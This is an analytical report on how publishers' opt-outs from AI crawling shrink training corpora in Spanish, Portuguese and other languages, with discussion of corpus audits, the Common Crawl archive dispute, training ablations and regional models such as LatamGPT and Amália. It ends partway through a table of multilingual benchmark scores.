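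FineWeb-2 comes closer to measuring the supply of training text, but it contains pages collected between 2013 and April 2024. Some site owners have since opted out, and audits have estimated how many tokens honoring those opt-outs would remove. A language's share might fall in newer crawls, but that could also happen because the crawler visited more sites in other languages.

A direct measure would count only the text on open sites. If site *i* holds w_i words, and b_i is 1 when it is closed to training and 0 when it is open, the open stock of a language is

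open text = Σ w_i (1 − b_i)

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* has data on language and blocking for the million most visited sites, but breaks blocking down by topic, popularity and political leaning, not by language. It also found that a recent Common Crawl sample had a similar mix of languages to those sites, except for a larger share of German, so Common Crawl does not seem to distort language shares much overall. But the comparison is too coarse to show a change within Portuguese or Spanish.

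No one has yet calculated the open stock for each language, but the figures per speaker give a rough idea of how much each could lose to closure. Danish would have to lose about 88% of its documents to have as few per speaker as Spanish has now. Bolivia could lose far less because it starts with few pages per person.

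## Audits of training corpora and what opt-outs remove

With a finished corpus, researchers can measure closure in words instead of sites. They check the robots.txt file of each site that supplied text, remove the sites that refuse AI crawlers, and compare the word counts before and after. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the sites behind English corpora. In 2025 a Swiss team removed closed sites from its own training text, in English and 1,811 other languages.

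### Early audits of English corpora

Longpre and colleagues examined C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three largely English corpora that draw heavily on Common Crawl. They found restrictions on 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains and on 3.4% of a random sample. These rates are out of date because many sites have since restricted access, but the gap between large sites and ordinary ones has lasted. Lawenda found a similar gap in Central Europe two years later.

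Audits based on robots.txt alone miss many refusals. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, adapted Longpre's coding scheme to CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion links to captioned images. They kept only images with English captions, because the legal force of a refusal depends on the country. The 50 largest domains supplied about 45% of the English set, and 60% of their images came from sites whose terms of service forbid scraping. At least a quarter of the English set therefore comes from such sites. The rate for text may differ, since image hosts are unlike newspapers, but an audit of robots.txt files would also miss the clause that ANJ wrote for Brazilian newspapers' terms of service.

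### How the builders of Apertus removed closed sites

Apertus is a family of open language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe how they applied opt-outs to the training text:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each supplied to FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb-2, and to FineWeb-2 itself. They took the top million from each list.
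2. They fetched each domain's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If there was no file, they treated the site as open.
3. If the file blocked at least one of 11 AI crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended, they removed all of the site's text. Their list also includes the asterisk that stands for all crawlers, which Lawenda left out.
4. They applied the removal to every earlier crawl, back to 2013.

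The last step is unusual. Most builders rely on CCBot having followed the rules on the day it visited, so their corpora still contain ten years of articles from a newspaper that closed in 2023. If the invented Recife newspaper had closed that year, an ordinary corpus would still contain its report on the 2019 bus fares but nothing on fares set after it closed, while the Apertus corpus would contain neither.

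| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss | Loss that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | about 8% | 6% to 10% |
| FineWeb-2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | about 4% | 2% to 6% |

English therefore appears to have lost about twice as large a share as the other languages combined. This agrees with the counts of news sites, where American publishers blocked AI crawlers much more often than Mexican or Polish ones.

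### Problems with the two percentages

The totals are rounded to two digits, so the English corpus could have shrunk from 4.85 to 4.55 trillion tokens (6%) or from 4.95 to 4.45 trillion (10%). At the extremes of rounding, English and the other languages could have lost the same share. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the losses as roughly 8% for English and 4% for the other languages. The difference is real if they calculated these percentages from exact totals, but the rounded totals produce the same percentages, so there is no way to tell which they used.

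The two corpora were also filtered differently. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational, and even its larger version keeps only about a third of FineWeb. FineWeb-2 had no such filter. Such a filter tends to favour some sites over others. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored three million pages with ten classifiers and found that differences between sites accounted for between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores. If sites with well-rated pages also block crawlers more often, which seems likely given what Longpre and colleagues found for large domains, the 8% is higher than it would have been for English web text as a whole.

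The total of 47 trillion tokens for FineWeb-2 is doubtful. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 4.57 billion documents, so the average document would have about 10,000 tokens, yet the average Spanish document in FineWeb-2 has about 590 words. A missing decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since 4.7 trillion tokens would average about 1,000 per document. If the same error affected both totals, the loss would still be 4%.

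A second set of tables in the appendix counts the removed documents, but the counts are far too small. The tables list 477,587 documents removed from FineWeb-2, which is 0.01% of the collection. A 4% loss would be about 180 million. The English table accounts for 6.7 billion characters, but the English data lost 400 billion tokens, and an English token usually covers several characters. The counts may come from a sample, but the appendix does not mention one.

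If they do come from a sample, they can still show which crawlers the closed sites had blocked.

| Crawler | Share of removed English documents | Share of removed documents in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 82% | 75% |
| CCBot | 64% | 50% |
| Google-Extended | 52% | 38% |
| ClaudeBot | 44% | 33% |
| Bytespider | 37% | 34% |

Removed English documents came from sites that blocked an average of 3.7 of the 11 crawlers, compared with 2.9 for other languages. Owners of non-English sites apparently write shorter blocklists, and half of the removed text in those languages came from sites that still allow Common Crawl's CCBot. A builder who relied on Common Crawl to honor opt-outs would keep that half. The loss outside English therefore depends heavily on how strictly a builder interprets an opt-out. The Apertus team interpreted opt-outs very strictly and removed all of a site's text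 even if the site blocked only ByteDance's crawler.

The method may have removed too much, because duplicates had already been deleted from FineWeb-2. If an agency story ran on both a closed newspaper's site and an open portal, and only the newspaper's copy survived, Apertus lost a text that the portal offered freely. Removing closed sites before duplicates would have kept the portal's copy.

### Spanish, Portuguese and smaller languages

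The token table gives a single figure for all languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues add that the losses were mostly in "high-resource European languages", meaning those with the most text. Of the 20 languages they treat as high-resource, 13 are European, including Spanish and Portuguese, and these 13 hold 59% of FineWeb-2's documents. If the entire loss was in these 13, and their share of tokens matched their share of documents, they would have lost about 7% on average, which is close to the English figure. The divide may therefore be between European languages, including English, and languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian.

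The remark may also mean only that most of the lost tokens were in the languages with the most tokens. Spanish and Portuguese could have lost less than 4% or more than 7%. The Portuguese loss was probably smaller than the German one, since Latin American sites seem fairly open, but that is a guess from site counts.

The method almost certainly understates closure for small languages, because it counted any site outside the team's list as open, whatever its robots.txt contained. The team checked at most two million domains. Vaughan (2025), in *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, counts 36.8 million registered domains in one Common Crawl release, so the list covered only about one domain in 20, though the listed domains hold far more than a twentieth of the text. Ranking by volume also favours languages with many large sites, so a mid-sized Galician or Slovak newspaper is less likely to make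 the top million than a Russian forum.

The audit also predates several changes. In January 2025, Cloudflare had not yet introduced its Content Signals, ANJ had not told Brazilian newspapers to close their sites to AI crawlers, and Shoptet's default was a year and a half away. Repeating the audit today would probably remove more, although the Shoptet shops would still pass unless the new audit also checked Content Signals.

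The same appendix lists 405.6 million Spanish documents in FineWeb-2, about 8% fewer than the 441.3 million that Penedo and colleagues report. The appendix's figure is for another release of the collection, before any removal, so the difference is not a loss to opt-outs.

The Apertus team published its filtering tools, so others can calculate the share of text lost in a single language by dividing the number of words on that language's closed sites by the number on all its sites. Doing this separately for .br and .pt addresses would show whether Brazil or Portugal lost a larger share, at least among sites that use their national domain.

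### How a small loss of tokens can be a large loss of news

Even an exact figure for Portuguese, such as a loss of 4% from a hypothetical corpus of 100 billion tokens, would not show what kind of text was removed.

| Kind of text (invented figures) | Tokens before (billions) | Share closed | Tokens lost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspapers | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Regional and local news | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
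| Shops, companies, forums and everything else | 93 | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Total | 100 | 4% | 4.0 |

The corpus is hardly smaller, but most of its national newspaper text has disappeared. In general the total loss is the sum of each kind's share of the corpus multiplied by the proportion of that kind that closed:

total loss = Σ (share of corpus × proportion closed)

If national newspapers make up 4% of the corpus, a total loss of 4% could mean that all of them closed to AI crawlers or that none did. The counts of news sites suggest that the corpus lost more than 4% of its newspaper text, because newspapers block AI crawlers several times as often as other sites.

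A builder can replace lost tokens but often can't replace lost news. Ostendorff, who works for Common Crawl's foundation, estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of high-quality pages on sites Common Crawl already knew about. In his simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per site and then crawled the best sites more deeply collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per visit as one that treated all sites alike. Common Crawl could use this method to make up a 4% shortage of well-written Portuguese, but the extra pages might come from university or cooking sites, which wouldn't cover local news such as a Recife council vote on bus fares.

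In July 2025, the Dutch research institute TNO announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that publishers would supply archives from more than 30 national and regional titles for the Dutch model GPT-NL. TNO expected the archives to double the amount of high-quality Dutch training data. GPT-NL started from a small base because it uses only legally obtained text, and the same archives would add much less to an ordinary web corpus. Still, a few dozen newspapers can account for a far larger share of the high-quality text in a mid-sized language than of its web pages.

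Builders' own filters remove much more text than opt-outs do. In the 20 languages it treated as high-resource, the Apertus team trained on only the best-rated third of documents, and later on only the best tenth. In nine languages, including Spanish and Portuguese, it also dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic, about as much as the opt-outs removed. Violence is one of the categories the classifier rates, so the filter may have removed some crime reporting. The language filter in *FLUX* (2026), an English-only corpus, discarded 81% of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl's March 2025 crawl. A company's decision to train mainly on English therefore removes far more Portuguese text than closure has so far.

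Quality filters can also magnify the effect of closure. Suppose a builder keeps the best third of a corpus, and the 4% on closed sites would all have passed the filter. The builder then loses 12% of the text it would have used. This is the worst case, but such filters are meant to keep text like reporting and reference works.

Comparisons between languages need similar care. Penedo and colleagues set their filters' thresholds separately for each language, using statistics from Wikipedia and other collections, because measures such as average word length vary widely between languages. If the threshold for a language was too strict, the filter may have removed good pages that were open to every crawler. Someone who saw only the finished corpus could easily attribute that loss to web closure.

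### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose to remove old pages, but other builders can keep them. Anyone can still download archived copies of a site that has since blocked CCBot, as Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* explains. American publishers are now trying to have those copies deleted.

In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association, wrote to Common Crawl about 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). It wanted Common Crawl to delete articles on request and prohibit AI uses in its terms (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). In June a second association, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist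 letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and remove everything already in the datasets, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Digital Content Next argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should have asked first.

Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the June letter, but he had answered similar complaints in November 2025. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) writes that the organisation responds promptly to removal requests but cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. It therefore leaves the addresses in those requests out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Skrenta also told *The Atlantic*, "You can't delete anything from it," as quoted in PPC Land's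 *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

The two sides therefore use "remove" in different senses. On the day Skrenta published his statement, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. If Skrenta's description applies to this case, the articles have disappeared from the search tools but remain in the files. *The Atlantic* had found the same for the *New York Times* and Danish publishers, whose articles were still available after Common Crawl agreed to remove them. Publishers who took the agreement to mean deletion have some reason to feel misled.

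The dispute about paywalls may also be partly a misunderstanding. Publishers allege that the archive contains subscriber articles, and Skrenta denies that CCBot goes behind paywalls. Both can be right, because if a newspaper hides an article only with a script, CCBot can copy it without logging in or evading anything.

### What deletion would change

Deleting the pages would not affect models already trained on them. It would also leave the text in FineWeb-2, whose makers have their own copy, and in the copies held by every company that downloaded the archive in earlier years. Deletion would mainly affect people who later build a corpus from the archive. They would have to do without the old articles, as the Apertus team chose to.

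The immediate effect would be on English. Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training* names only American members of Digital Content Next, among them the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and NPR. But publishers' groups in Denmark, France and the Netherlands have made their own requests, and a precedent set by American publishers would help them. The two million Dutch articles equal about 1.5% of the Dutch documents in FineWeb-2. As with the invented Portuguese newspapers, that small share could include a large part of what the Dutch press has published online.

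Builders can respect these requests without any deletion. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of the archive did not know about them. The list includes the BBC, Reuters and *Le Monde*, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 sites. Builders can use the list as a filter, as the Apertus team did with robots.txt. For publishers, the weakness of this arrangement is that builders can choose not to apply the filter, a choice that deletion would remove.

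Removing pages from Common Crawl's archive would also widen the gap between old and new corpus builders. A large company can keep the copies it downloaded years ago, send out its own crawler and buy licences. A university in Lisbon or Recife that starts a Portuguese corpus next year would have only what remained in the archive. If Common Crawl deleted whole sites, including their robots.txt files, researchers would lose evidence too. Lawenda could date Shoptet's default only because the archive had kept older copies of those files.

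## Training experiments with and without restricted or local text

Researchers can show that losing closed sites' text lowers a model's score only by training the model twice, with and without that text, and keeping everything else the same. Such experiments are rare because training is expensive, and apparently nobody has run one on closed Portuguese or Spanish sites. The closest are an experiment on English opt-outs and another on Norwegian newspapers and books.

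### English models without the closed sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus also used to train Apertus. Like the Apertus team, they removed the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, each for 100 billion tokens. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a commercial chatbot has.

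The gap in general knowledge was close to zero. Averaged over ten standard tests, the model trained with the closed sites scored 42.5% and the one trained without them scored 42.8%. The second model led only because it scored five points higher on one test, Winogrande. On the other nine, the model with the closed sites was ahead by 0.3 points on average. Models this small do little better than chance on some of these tests. On CommonsenseQA, both scored about 20%, which is what random guessing among its five answer choices would give. Scores that low can't fall much further, so such a test would miss a real loss of knowledge.

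Fan and colleagues then also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This removed another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%. The model did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to matter most, probably because other sites repeat the news. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did after the closed sites were removed. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

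Training without closed sites did weaken some specialised knowledge. The model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool a model. In a second experiment, the team trained a model only on open sites, then added one kind of closed text near the end of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding medical sites had raised the score on questions from biomedical papers from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding news sites did not help with questions about Reuters articles.

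Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 factual questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained with text from the closed sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without it answered 27.5%. They count this as a loss of specific knowledge, but with 1,000 questions, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance. Another model, trained without the closed text until all of it was added in the last tenth of training, scored 26.9%, lower than the model trained without any of it.

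The near-zero gap in English does not show that closures would do as little harm in Portuguese. The English corpus held more than four trillion tokens and each of the two models read only 100 billion, so the experiment changed the mix of text without reducing the amount. A developer who already uses every good Portuguese page has no spare text to replace pages that close. An unusually large number of sites also repeat English news. If the *New York Times* blocks crawlers, thousands of other pages still carry its reporting, but the invented Recife newspaper may be the only outlet that explained why the bus fare went up. None of the tests covered anything so local. The experiment does show that removing 8% of the text in a language with plenty of it, including its largest newspapers, can leave a model's scores on general tests almost unchanged. Fan and colleagues leave open whether this holds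 for larger models, which can store more facts and so could lose more.

### Newspapers and books in Norwegian models

The Norwegian experiment began after organisations representing Norwegian publishers demanded compensation in late 2023 for the use of their works in AI training. The culture ministry told the National Library to measure what the works contribute to a model. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. It also got paywalled articles through agreements with Schibsted, Amedia and the broadcasters NRK and TV 2. Much of this text is inaccessible to web crawlers.

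In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models of seven billion parameters each, using 270,000 hours of processor time. A "base" corpus of 40 billion words left out the books and newspapers that publishers control, apart from some newspapers already in older open collections. An "extended" corpus of 82 billion words included them. The team trained one model on each corpus for the same number of steps and scored both on 28 tasks, ranging from grammar and translation to quizzes about Norway. The model trained on the extended corpus did 6.7% better on average.

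To see which texts were responsible, the team trained copies of the finished base model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different part of the protected material.

| Text added | Words (billions) | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction | 12.4 | +3.2% |
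| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain, with fewer words than the non-fiction books. The percentages are probably too high, because each of these models had about 16% more training than the base model it is compared with, and the team did not train a copy of the base model for the same 10,000 extra steps on its original text. Some of the 6.4% may come from the extra steps alone. The extra training can't explain the nearly eight-point difference between the newspaper and fiction models, since both got the same amount. The choice of tasks might explain part of that difference, since several use reviews, factual passages or quiz questions. De la Rosa and colleagues want new tests that would give fiction a fairer chance. The model trained on fiction did produce the most varied prose.

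The comparison between the base and extended models avoids the problem of extra steps, but the two corpora differ in more than protected text. The extended corpus is 42 billion words larger, and only 26 billion of those words come from protected books and newspapers. Much of the rest is English and Scandinavian text, which the team added to keep the proportions between languages the same. The 6.7% therefore measures the combined effect of adding protected text and having more text of any kind.

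The benefit of the protected text nearly disappeared when the team started from an existing model instead of from scratch. They repeated the base and extended runs on top of Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mostly on English. Both versions beat the models trained from scratch on most skills, and the difference between the two was too small for the team to tell whether it was real. On world knowledge, which includes a quiz from NRK, the version without the protected text came first. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on enough text may gain little from more, whatever its quality, or that Mistral 7B's original training data may already have included similar Norwegian material. Mistral has not published that data, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

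This second result matters more for commercial chatbots, which are much more like the Mistral-based models than the ones trained from scratch on Norwegian. It suggests that withholding Norwegian newspapers from training would do little harm to a large company's model on tests of this kind. The harm would fall on a university or library that wants to train a model from scratch on its own language.

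The Norwegian team also tested the effect of a small closure that it had not planned. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a reinterpretation of the agreements that had allowed their newspapers into the base corpus. The team removed about a billion words, or 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models, which performed about as well as the originals.

### What can replace missing text

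A developer without enough Portuguese text can train on the same pages several times, add text in a related language, or generate or machine-translate more text. The Norwegian team relied on the first two methods. It trained its base model on the corpus about three times, and both corpora included Swedish, Danish, Icelandic and English text.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated what repetition and other languages are worth. (Shayne Longpre also led the 2024 audit of English corpora.) They ran 774 training experiments on models of up to eight billion parameters, using a collection derived from Common Crawl. They measured *loss*, the average of −log p that training tries to lower, on text the models had not seen. Their formula for it is

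loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. D is the effective amount of text. It is the sum of what the language's own text is worth and what text in other languages is worth, with each related language weighted by how much it helps:

D = S(own language) + Σ τᵢ S(related language i) + τ S(all other text)

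If τ for Spanish were 0.2 in a Portuguese model, five Spanish tokens would be worth one Portuguese token. The function S discounts repetition. As long as the model reads each page once, S is simply the number of tokens. If it has U different tokens and reads R tokens in all, counting repeats, then

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(R/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a builder has 10 billion tokens of Portuguese. Four passes over this text total 40 billion tokens but are equivalent to only 25.5 billion new ones. No number of passes can make the text equivalent to more than U(1 + 1/λ) new tokens, here 30 billion. If half the text becomes restricted, that limit drops to 15 billion. Repetition therefore postpones a shortage without removing it. Longpre and colleagues saw their curves for Hindi and Swahili flatten as the models trained repeatedly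 on the same pages.

For transfer between languages, the team compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. Let d be the 42 billion tokens that the first model read and s the total that the second needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

score = (2d − s) / d

A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hindered, because the two-language model needed the same amount of first-language text as the one-language model. If adding Spanish let a Portuguese model reach the same level after 63 billion tokens in total, the score would be 0.5.

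Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan helped each other, and so did Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and Spanish for 13. Most pairs scored below zero, though, with an average of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so adding a language at random usually hurts performance in a model of this size (two billion parameters). The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from related signals.

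Larger mixtures need less text in each language. According to the fitted formula, a builder who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep loss from rising, which works out to 32% less text per language. If opt-outs shrank a Portuguese corpus by a few per cent, text in other languages could more than make up for the effect on loss.

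Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of them are predictable from grammar and general knowledge. A model that never learned about a Recife council vote would have almost the same loss as one that had. The *ATLAS* formula is therefore a poor guide to a model's local knowledge after closure, though it is a good guide to its fluency.

Translated and machine-written text has the same weakness. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes using a great deal of it in post-training Amália, Portugal's national model. The team translated example conversations into European Portuguese and had Google's Gemma 3 write answers to others. They trained their own translation system because models tend to translate into the Brazilian variety. Such text gives a model practice in the language, but a translated conversation keeps the original's subject matter.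 Gemma can only write what it has already learned, so it can't supply any local news that was closed off before Google could collect it.

Books translated by people may help more. In the Norwegian experiments, adding them raised the average score, and only adding fiction lowered it. The caution about extra training steps also applies to this result.

### Models with added local text

Several countries have trained models on more local text than a general model gets. Most start from an existing model because that takes less computation. Slides from a 2026 summit in Lima, published by NTT DATA (2026), give estimated training times for the Latin American model LatamGPT, using the common rule that the number of calculations is six times the parameters times the tokens. With 70 billion parameters, training from scratch on two trillion tokens would take 39 days on 128 processors, while training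 a finished model on another 300 billion would take six. In experiments with two-billion-parameter models, Longpre and colleagues found that starting from a multilingual model gave lower loss than starting from scratch until training passed 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

A controlled test of local text's effect would take two copies of the same starting model, train both further on equal amounts of text, one with local text and one without, and then give them identical post-training. None of the comparisons below meets all these conditions, and some of the best-known figures come only from developers' launch announcements.

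#### Sabiá in Brazil

The Brazilian company Maritaca AI came fairly close to comparing models with and without local text when it built its first models. It further trained existing models, including two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, on about 7.8 billion tokens of Portuguese. According to *PoETa v2* (2025), this text came from ClueWeb 2022, a large web crawl. Maritaca's report, *Sabiá* (2023), compares the models before and after the Portuguese training. The gains were largest on entrance exams for Brazilian universities, and substantial on a set of tweets full of slang and references to Brazilian popular culture.

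Maritaca did not give a comparison copy of the model the same amount of extra training on other text. Still, extra training of any kind should have helped about as much on tests translated from English as on tests written by Brazilians, and the gains were greater on the Brazilian tests. This is probably the best evidence that a few billion tokens of Portuguese web text can improve a model's knowledge of Brazil. The starting models of the time had been trained on very little Portuguese, so the same tokens would presumably add less today.

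The claims for later versions are harder to interpret. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best model matched or beat GPT-4 on 23 of 64 Brazilian exams and beat GPT-3.5 on 58, but these are another company's models and differ in size, training data and other ways. Maritaca has also disclosed little about how it trained Sabiá-2 and Sabiá-3, as *PoETa v2* notes, so outsiders can't judge how much newspaper text helped the models or on what terms Maritaca used it.

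*Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with added Brazilian legal text. Two of the researchers work for Jusbrasil, a Brazilian legal information company. They report better legal drafting than in earlier versions, but they also changed three later stages of training, so the legal text may not account for all of the improvement. Laws and court rulings are public documents, so a newspaper's opt-out doesn't affect them.

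#### LatamGPT

LatamGPT, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), is the largest of these projects. Rivero (2026) reports in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* that Chile's then-president, Gabriel Boric, presented the model in February 2026, saying "we're defending our identity and our right to exist". CENIA's director argued that a foreign model would probably mention George Washington if asked for a classroom example.

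CENIA further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 297 billion tokens, with material from 20 countries and more than 75 institutions, according to a copy of the model's description on Hugging Face. The local sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia (Brookings, *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*). Institutions supplied such text with permission, so web closure hardly affects it. Meta's Llama licence covers the model. Microsoft promised $250,000 in computing credits in October 2026, but the agreement did not settle the terms on which others may change or reuse the model, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

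CENIA released the model on 1 June 2026 without any test scores. The independent evaluation *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compared it with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, which was built from the same base model, and with two newer models less than half its size. All the tests were in Spanish.

| Test | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, Latin American culture (104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
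| Trueque, Latin American culture (500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Training on 297 billion tokens improved the CHOCLO score by 1.9 points over Llama. CHOCLO has so many questions that this gain isn't chance, but it is small. CENIA made both the model and the test, so the two may draw on some of the same sources. The 2.6-point gain on Trueque could be chance, because that test has only 500 questions.

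*What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* attributes the larger lead over Gemma and Qwen to the regional corpus, but this seems to overstate the corpus's effect. Llama had no such corpus and also beat Gemma by six points on CHOCLO, so most of LatamGPT's lead over Gemma must have another source. Size is the obvious candidate, because a model with 70 billion parameters can store more obscure facts than one with 31 billion.

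CENIA's chat model scored almost 16 points lower than Meta's in academic subjects and 10 points lower in mathematics. The evaluators suspect *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns from new text. They can't separate this from the effects of post-training, because Meta and CENIA tuned their chat versions differently and CENIA has not released the model as it stood before tuning. For the same reason, it isn't certain that the regional text produced the gain on CHOCLO.

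In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) found that PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, correctly answered 82.0% of their Spanish questions about Latin America, compared with 83.9% for Mistral's medium-sized general model. This result also doesn't support the idea that regional models know far more about their region.

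#### Amália in Portugal

Amália's builders drew on Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, a kind of source that most countries lack. The archive has saved public web pages for years and opens them after a one-year embargo. Simplício and colleagues copied 195 terabytes from its data centre, removed every page from a .br address to keep Brazilian Portuguese out, and filtered the rest down to 5.8 billion tokens. They also deleted personal data such as e-mail addresses, but they describe no step that checks for publishers' opt-outs.

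They mixed this text into the last phase of pretraining for EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages. It made up about 5% of the tokens in that phase. They then post-trained the model in two rounds, one with example answers and one with pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | School exams, multiple choice | School exams, written answers | Keeping to European Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
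| EuroLLM-9B | 55.2 | 56.1 | 70.5 |
| Amália after the first round | 63.1 | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| Amália after the second round | 68.4 | 66.0 | 95.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.3 | 76.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.8 | 77.3 | 18.9 |

Amália scores 13 points higher than EuroLLM on Portugal's national school exams. At least five of those points came from the second round of post-training, which added no text from the Arquivo.pt web archive. The archive text could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the remaining eight points, because the first round of post-training also differed from EuroLLM's and the last phase of pretraining included 60 billion further tokens with more computer code.

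The exams only partly measure local knowledge, because they cover mathematics and biology as well as Portuguese history and geography. Alibaba's Qwen does best on them with no special attention to Portugal, but it answers in something close to Brazilian Portuguese even when the user asks for the European variety. Amália is far better at writing European Portuguese, and its final version also beat Gemma 3 on questions about words and expressions tied to Portuguese culture. A modest amount of text from one country, together with suitable post-training, seems to be enough to teach a model that country's way of writing. This is encouraging for Portugal, whose pages make up a small part of the Portuguese-language web. Post-training alone may not be enough, since Gervásio, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned for European Portuguese, kept to that variety no better than Llama itself (24.7 against 27.8).

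#### ALIA in Spain and GPT-NL in the Netherlands

Spain's government programme, ALIA, works through the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which has released a family of open models called Salamandra. Simplício and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter version in Portuguese. Although its developers focused on Iberian languages, it scored 37.7% on the multiple-choice exams, below the 45.0% of OLMo 2, an American model trained almost entirely on English. Salamandra's weakness in mathematics explains some of the gap. It kept to European Portuguese much better than OLMo 2 did. The scores don't measure whether Salamandra knows more about Spain than a general model does, but they do show that training on local text doesn't make up for weak reasoning.

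The Dutch model GPT-NL, with its legally obtained text and newspaper archives, has the clearest licence of all. TNO forecast how much Dutch text the archives would add, but not how they would affect what the model knows. GPT-NL's builders know exactly which pages came from publishers, and they train from scratch, which is when newspapers matter most, as the Norwegian results suggest. They could run the experiment that is still missing by training a second model without the archives and comparing the two models' answers to questions about Dutch courts, councils and bus fares.

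## Benchmark results outside English

No one has run that experiment yet, so most of the evidence about models' competence outside English comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers put to finished models. On translations of an American exam, the best models now do almost as well in Spanish and Portuguese as in English. They do much worse on local facts that people seldom write about in English, and closure would affect models' knowledge of those facts first.

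### Translated exams

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in English that covers 57 subjects, from school physics to professional law. Many developers translate its questions to compare a model's performance across languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for the company's late-2026 models on Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages. The table shows each score as a percentage of the same model's score in English.

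| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
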